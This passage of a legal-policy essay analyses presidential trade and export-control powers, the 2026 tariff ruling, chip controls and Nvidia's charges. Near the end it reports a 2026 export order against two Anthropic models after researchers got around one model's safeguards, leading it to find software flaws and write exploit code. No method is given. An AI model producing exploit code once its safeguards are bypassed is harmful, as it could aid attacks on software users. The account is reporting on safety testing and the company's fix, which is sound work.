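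Judge Jimmie Reyna dissented. He feared that the majority had done "what not even Congress can legitimately do" and handed the president Congress's power over tariffs. Four of the six judges who heard the case thought the tariff increase unlawful, but the other two formed the majority on the higher court. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2022.

Claussen and Meyer concede that the majority never explicitly adopted the government's constitutional argument, but write that "it might as well have". This is hard to prove, because the majority gave reasons based on wording and past practice that judges with no special deference to presidents could have accepted. In practice, once Commerce has found a threat, a president who announces a general plan on time can keep changing the tariffs on that product indefinitely. The court allowed that some late actions might go too far, but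 did not explain how to identify them.

### Three reforms and the veto

Since the courts were unlikely to restore the balance, Claussen and Meyer propose three changes that Congress could make.

Under the first proposal, a tariff or other trade restriction imposed under an economic security statute would lapse after 90 or 180 days unless Congress voted to extend it. The president could still act quickly in a crisis, but he would need a simple majority in both houses to keep the restriction, and a fast-track procedure would guarantee a vote. At present, he can veto any law that Congress passes to stop him. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot avoid the veto by cancelling executive action through a resolution that never goes to the president.

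They list Section 232, part of Section 301 and IEEPA as examples of the statutes they mean. They do not mention ECRA, under which BIS issues most chip controls, so a law limited to their examples would leave those controls in place indefinitely.

The second reform concerns the hundreds of trade agreements that presidents have made without Congress's approval. The executive could no longer use an agreement as the legal basis for letting goods in or out of the country, or for regulating them inside it, unless Congress had authorised the agreement beforehand or approved it afterwards. The president could still negotiate whatever he liked and carry out a deal through powers he had under other statutes. The reform would probably not have prevented the government from suspending the Affiliates Rule as part of its 2025 deal with China, for instance, because BIS used its ordinary power over export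 rules to do so.

Third, Congress would take trade appeals away from the Federal Circuit. One of its judges, Timothy Dyk, estimated in 2018 that patents took up more than 80 percent of the court's time. No other appeals court hears these trade cases, so none can disagree with it, and disagreements between appeals courts are one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case. Judge Taranto wrote all four of the Section 232 opinions that Claussen and Meyer discuss. They would send appeals to the D.C. Circuit, which specialises in administrative law, or straight to the Supreme Court from three-judge panels of the Court of International Trade.

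Moving the appeals might help importers, but it would do little for companies fighting export controls, because the D.C. Circuit ruled against Changji Esquel.

All three reforms need a president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. The authors admit that this is a serious obstacle, and that many members of Congress like what presidents do with these powers, especially against China. They propose putting the limits into a large trade bill that also gives the president something he wants, such as new authority to negotiate. Congress passed such a package in 1988, the year it added the Section 232 deadlines. The Federal Circuit later read those deadlines so loosely that they did not stop Trump's tariff on Turkey. A new time limit would therefore need to be much harder to reinterpret.

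### Presidential regulation

Meyer and Sitaraman warned in 2023 that presidents would use foreign affairs powers to run the domestic economy. In *Presidential Regulation* (2025), they argue that this has become an established way of governing. They define presidential regulation as a president's use of his own statutory or constitutional powers to regulate the US economy in ways Congress did not explicitly contemplate. It differs from what Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, called "presidential administration", in which a president tells agencies how to use their powers.

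Presidential regulation has three features. The president uses his own powers rather than an agency's. Courts review his actions less strictly. He also faces fewer procedural requirements, since the APA does not apply to him and he can cut short the usual bargaining between departments. Trump used such powers to restrict foreign equipment in the electricity grid, and Biden used them to promote heat pumps and to limit sales of Americans' personal data abroad.

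Presidents had done this occasionally since the eighteenth century. The authors give four causes for its recent growth:

- Polarisation has left Congress unable to pass much legislation.
- Lawyers on both the left and the right have developed broader theories of presidential power.
- The Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to defend ambitious rules, which makes it more attractive for the president to act himself.
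- Courts still defer to presidents on foreign affairs, and almost any economic policy now has a foreign side.

Richard Murphy, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suspects the decline of Congress matters most. This is plausible, since a president has less reason to stretch a statute from 1950 or 1977 if he can get a new one. The third cause is more troubling for critics of executive power, because it means strict review of agencies can push decisions towards the president, who is harder to challenge.

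Chip controls only partly fit the definition of presidential regulation. BIS is an agency, and Congress explicitly gave it power over exports. But its rules are subject to the weak judicial review and light procedure that worry Meyer and Sitaraman. Nvidia's deal to pay for its H20 licences fits better, because Trump announced it himself and no statute provides for it.

### Biden's order on AI

One of the article's examples is Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which placed duties on two groups of companies under two different statutes.

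The order imposed its duties on model developers under the Defense Production Act. As the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the order used the act's power to gather information from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are powerful general-purpose models that could also help someone cause serious harm. Developers had to tell the government about their training, cybersecurity and safety test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). The requirements initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report those too.

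For cloud providers, which rent out computing power, the order relied on IEEPA and on a national emergency that Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could assist such attacks. IEEPA suited this purpose because the customers were foreign, but it would have been a poor basis for regulating an American company that trained a model on its own machines.

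Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act could support the rules for developers. A Mercatus Center policy brief argues that earlier presidents had used the act for physical shortages and production crises, and that Biden lacked authority for parts of the order. In the order's defence, it only required developers to report to the government, and they did not need permission to train or release a model.

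Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question. Meyer and Sitaraman consider presidential regulation less stable than legislation or ordinary agency rules, and the order is a good example because a new president undid it with a signature. The statute remained available for other purposes. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make the AI company Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

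### The State Department's notice of March 2025

The second Trump administration also tried to free agencies from the procedures that a president can already avoid. On 14 March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio published a notice declaring that the APA's exception for foreign affairs functions covers all efforts by any federal agency to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders. An agency that accepted this interpretation could make rules on such movement without first asking for public comment.

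Claussen and Meyer (2025), in *The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'*, replied that Congress never meant the exception to apply so broadly. Nearly every agency now regulates something with an international aspect, so Rubio's reading would exempt much of the government's work from ordinary procedure. They expected courts to keep reading the exception narrowly, especially since the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in 2024 and told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

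They thought the notice would achieve little alone but could help the government oppose early injunctions. To get one, a challenger has to show that it will probably win, and the notice gave government lawyers a new way to cast doubt on that. The administration had good reason to want this help, because courts had set aside agency actions in 192 of 246 cases during Trump's first term, mostly for procedural failures or poor reasoning.

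For chip controls the notice changed almost nothing, even though Rubio included technology, because ECRA's own exemption from the APA is already wider.

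## The 2026 tariff ruling and its meaning for chip and AI export controls

The State Department's notice dealt with procedure. Trump's 2025 tariffs raised the more basic question of whether the president had the power to impose them at all. He declared two national emergencies under IEEPA, one over illegal drugs and one over the trade deficit, and used them to tax imports from nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods rose from 10 percent in February to 145 percent in April. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

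### What the justices agreed on

The government relied on two words in IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the power to regulate something does not normally include the power to tax it. The government could not name another statute in which "regulate" included taxing, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission's power to regulate share trading does not let it tax those trades. The same passage of IEEPA covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

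Six justices joined that reasoning and agreed that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, as Meyer and his colleagues had argued in their brief. But the government had already conceded this, so the Court did not have to choose between rival accounts of the history.

Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part that applied the major questions doctrine. They wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes or for tariffs because of their connection to foreign affairs. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented and would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. The Court therefore has no majority on whether the doctrine applies to trade statutes.

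The majority also did not decide whether the President has inherent authority to impose tariffs in wartime. The government had cited old cases about tariffs during armed conflict, and the majority set them aside "regardless of what they might mean for the President's inherent wartime authority".

The ruling did not end Trump's tariffs. The same day, he put a 10 percent tariff on nearly all imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits such tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days. His administration then opened new Section 301 investigations. Section 232 survived the ruling because its text mentions duties.

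One of the reforms Claussen and Meyer proposed in 2024 was to take trade appeals away from the Federal Circuit, because they thought it deferred too much to presidents. The case is awkward for that proposal because the Federal Circuit had also ruled against these tariffs. Judge Taranto, who wrote the Section 232 opinions that Claussen and Meyer criticised, dissented from that ruling with three colleagues.

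### The history of the foreign commerce power

In a 2026 article on the foreign commerce power, Claussen and Meyer go further than the Court did. They argue that Congress alone has power over tariffs and all other trade regulation, even in wartime.

They start with Britain because defenders of presidential power often trace it to the powers of the British monarch. The monarch had lost control of tariffs long before Americans wrote their Constitution. Charles I collected customs duties without Parliament's consent, but Parliament outlawed the practice in 1641, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 confirmed the ban. Their best example comes from 1713, when Britain and France ended a war with a peace treaty and a separate commercial treaty. The Crown could make peace alone, but it needed a law to lower the duties on French goods. The House of Commons rejected the bill after the wool and wine trades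 objected, even though the government had offered the lower duties partly to secure the peace.

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, the delegates argued over whether Congress or the states should control trade, and whether Congress should need a two-thirds majority to regulate it. Claussen and Meyer find no delegate who proposed giving that power to the president. Silence is usually weak evidence, but it is stronger here because delegates who did not trust a bare majority of Congress with trade are unlikely to have meant one person to control it.

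The early embargoes are the closest of their examples to modern export controls. In June 1794, with Britain and France at war, Congress let George Washington stop ships from leaving port "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". He could use this power only while Congress was not in session, and any embargo would lapse fifteen days after Congress returned. In 1807 Congress imposed an embargo itself and left Thomas Jefferson to enforce it and grant exceptions. James Madison asked Congress for an embargo in July 1813, during a war with Britain, and did not get it until December.

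These episodes show that presidents went to Congress, but they are weaker evidence that presidents thought they had to, since Madison may have wanted Congress to share the blame for an unpopular measure. *Little v. Barreme*, the 1804 case about the navy captain, is better evidence because the Supreme Court enforced Congress's limits against a military order. The 1794 law is awkward for critics of modern delegations because Congress set almost no standard for when Washington could act and relied on a time limit instead.

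### The case for the president

Saikrishna Prakash and Michael Ramsey published an influential defence of presidential power over foreign affairs in 2001. They argue that "the executive power", which Article II gives the president, included the monarch's powers over foreign affairs in eighteenth-century usage, so the president holds any of those powers that the Constitution does not give to someone else. Other scholars think the phrase meant only the power to carry out laws. But even if Prakash and Ramsey are right, the Constitution gives power over foreign commerce to Congress. They themselves cite the 1794 embargo law as a sign that Congress thought the president could not impose an embargo on his own authority. Their theory therefore supports presidential control of diplomacy much better than presidential control of trade.

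Justice Thomas disagrees with Claussen and Meyer more directly about British history. In his dissent, he called the power to impose tariffs a prerogative of the king and concluded that Congress may delegate it to the president without the usual limits. Gorsuch replied that tariffs had stopped being a royal prerogative by about 1400. Even under Thomas's view, the president has only the tariff power that Congress delegates.

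The argument from long practice is more serious. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1952 that when presidents have long done something with Congress's knowledge and without challenge, the practice can become part of what "executive power" means. Presidents have dominated trade policy since the 1930s and have made hundreds of trade agreements that Congress never approved. In 2018 Justice Department lawyers relied partly on the president's foreign affairs powers to conclude that he could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress's approval.

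Claussen and Meyer answer that the present Supreme Court cares more about founding-era practice than modern practice, and that Congress can hardly have accepted agreements nobody told it about. The first answer is a prediction about judges, and it has exceptions. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Court held that the president has exclusive power to recognise foreign states, and they acknowledge that the opinion did not rest on original meaning. A judge who takes practice seriously could reasonably reject their view of trade agreements. Practice helps the president less on tariffs and export controls, because presidents have nearly always cited a statute for those. Even when the old export law expired, they kept the controls going under another statute, IEEPA, rather than claiming they needed none.

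### Meyer's earlier warning about judges

Claussen and Meyer want courts to read trade statutes the way they read domestic economic statutes, without extra deference to the president. They welcome Roberts's refusal to exempt tariffs from the major questions doctrine. They also describe that refusal as a holding of the Court, although only three justices joined it.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 article, in which Meyer and Sitaraman warned against applying the doctrine consistently to economic weapons. Both articles oppose an exemption for foreign affairs, but the 2026 article treats consistency as an improvement and does not discuss its possible drawbacks in a conflict with China.

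Meyer could hold both views if he thinks that the president has no trade power of his own and that courts should read Congress's grants of power generously at home and abroad. In that case, Kagan's approach would suit him better than Roberts's. Alternatively, he may have changed his mind after the 2025 tariffs. The 2026 article does not mention the earlier warning, so it does not show which explanation is right.

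### Chip controls after the ruling

In their 2026 article, Claussen and Meyer mention export controls only in a list of commercial powers that the executive now exercises. But they write that the history gives no reason to separate tariffs from other matters of foreign commerce, and much of that history is about embargoes. Their argument therefore applies to chip controls, though they do not work out the consequences.

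The argument does not make those controls unlawful, because ECRA expressly authorises export controls. But if a control went beyond ECRA, then under this argument the government could not defend it by citing the president's own responsibility for national security, or ask a court to read ECRA more broadly on that ground. Meyer has not written this about ECRA, but it follows from what he says about trade statutes generally.

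Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, thinks the controls are more open to legal challenge. He uses a test from Gorsuch's opinion to consider whether the president would have any power left if the statute failed, and concludes that for civilian technology the president would have none. He also compares ECRA, which allows controls for "foreign policy" purposes, with the open-ended power that the Court refused to find in IEEPA.

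That comparison goes too far, because Trump lost on the ground that IEEPA never mentions tariffs, whereas ECRA is entirely about export controls. IEEPA also lets the president "prohibit" exports in an emergency, and the ruling left that power intact, so the government could rely on that statute as well. Six justices also took positions that favour the controls. Three would keep the major questions doctrine out of foreign affairs altogether, and the other three thought it unnecessary even to rule against the tariffs.

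Del Terzo is more cautious about chips with clear military uses, because the president's role as commander in chief might give him some independent authority over them. Claussen and Meyer's history suggests that it doesn't, since Madison asked Congress for an embargo even though he was commander in chief during a war.

### If the October 2022 controls had expired

The reform that would affect chip controls most would make trade restrictions lapse after 90 or 180 days unless Congress extended them. Duke Law's *The Role of Congress When it Comes to Tariffs* (2026), based on an interview with Meyer, describes it as a limit on tariffs under laws such as Sections 232 and 301. The article does not apply the reform to export controls, but Congress could write it to cover them.

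If a 180-day limit had been in place when BIS issued its controls on 7 October 2022, they would have lapsed on 5 April 2023 unless both houses of Congress had voted to keep them. With a 90-day limit, they would have lapsed on 5 January 2023. The House of Representatives was then on its third day of trying to elect a speaker and could not pass anything, so Congress would have needed to vote before Christmas.

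Congress might well have approved the controls, since both parties distrust China. The vote would have forced members to take responsibility for the controls, given Nvidia and its customers someone to lobby in public, and given Chinese buyers a date to wait for. Officials often rewrite these rules. If each new version needed its own vote, Congress would also have had to vote on the tightened chip thresholds of October 2023, and the data-centre rule of November 2026 would need a vote by 18 May 2027.

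A sunset would not check decisions to loosen controls, because it only ends restrictions. When BIS began to consider licences for H200 sales to China in January 2026, many critics thought it was allowing too much, but a sunset would not have given Congress an automatic vote on the change.

### Nvidia's payments

In December 2025 Trump followed his demand for 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue with a 25 percent charge on sales of the H200 to China. Dong explains that the second charge, unlike the first, is an import duty. The H200 is made in Taiwan, and the US government requires chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. On 14 January 2026 Trump used Section 232 to put a 25 percent duty on the chips when they arrive. He exempted chips for American data centres, research and almost every other domestic use, so in practice the duty falls on chips bound for China.

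If Meyer is right that the president has no trade power of his own, a statute must authorise each charge. No statute authorises the 15 percent charge, and Dong argues that it breaks ECRA's ban on licence fees because a share of sales is still a fee. A court could probably hear that claim, because the ban is the kind of clear, specific prohibition that Changji Esquel could not identify.

The 25 percent charge is harder to challenge, because Section 232 allows duties. Dong replies that the section exists to deal with harmful imports, and that a government worried about imported chips would not exempt nearly all of them. This is persuasive, but the Federal Circuit has read Section 232 broadly before.

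The Constitution may forbid the charge even if the statutes allow it. The Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles ..." This binds Congress too, so Meyer's usual remedy of a vote in Congress could not make a tax on exports lawful. The clause might not cover the H20, because it went to China without passing through the United States. Routing the H200 through the country gave the government an import it could tax, but also made the charge look much more like a tax on American exports.

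*Learning Resources* was decided three weeks after Dong's article was published, and it slightly supports her argument. All six justices in the majority agreed that a power to regulate trade does not include a power to tax it, and they repeated that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Nvidia has little reason to sue, because it wants the licences. Dong suggests other plaintiffs, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that could lose Chinese customers, and states such as California, which collects less corporate tax if Nvidia's income falls. In January 2026 she was still calling for someone to bring the case. The charge has mattered less since Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 to China. Meyer does not mention the payments in the 2026 article or the Duke interview.

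### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

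Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the method could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a milder account, in which the researchers got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

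Commerce did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein thinks it relied on the ECRA regulations, which let BIS impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. Those regulations also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The letter that ended the dispute supports his view. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the letter said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the models, including for these "deemed" exports.

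It is less clear that using a model over the internet is an export. A control on the model's weights would fit the law best, but customers never receive the weights, so it would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The government might also treat particular dangerous answers as controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use goes further than either, and export rules have not traditionally covered people abroad who use American software remotely. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such access under export controls.

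Meyer's argument would matter most on this point, though his 2026 article covers events only up to March and so does not discuss the order. A government defending the full ban could argue that the president's duty to protect the country fills any gap in ECRA, or at least justifies a broad reading of "export". If Congress alone controls foreign commerce, neither argument works, and the government would need to show that the statute itself grants the power.

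Even so, Anthropic might have lost in court, because a mistaken reading of the word "export" might not be enough to pass the strict test that Changji Esquel failed.

The dispute ended before any court had to rule on it. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and supply computing power for government research.

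Anthropic presents these promises as cooperation, some of which began before the order. They still resemble what Meyer and Sitaraman call presidential regulation, because the government used a power over exports to obtain AI safety commitments from an American company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to the Tunisian site Noqta. A 90-day sunset would not have brought the order before Congress, because the government lifted it after eighteen days.
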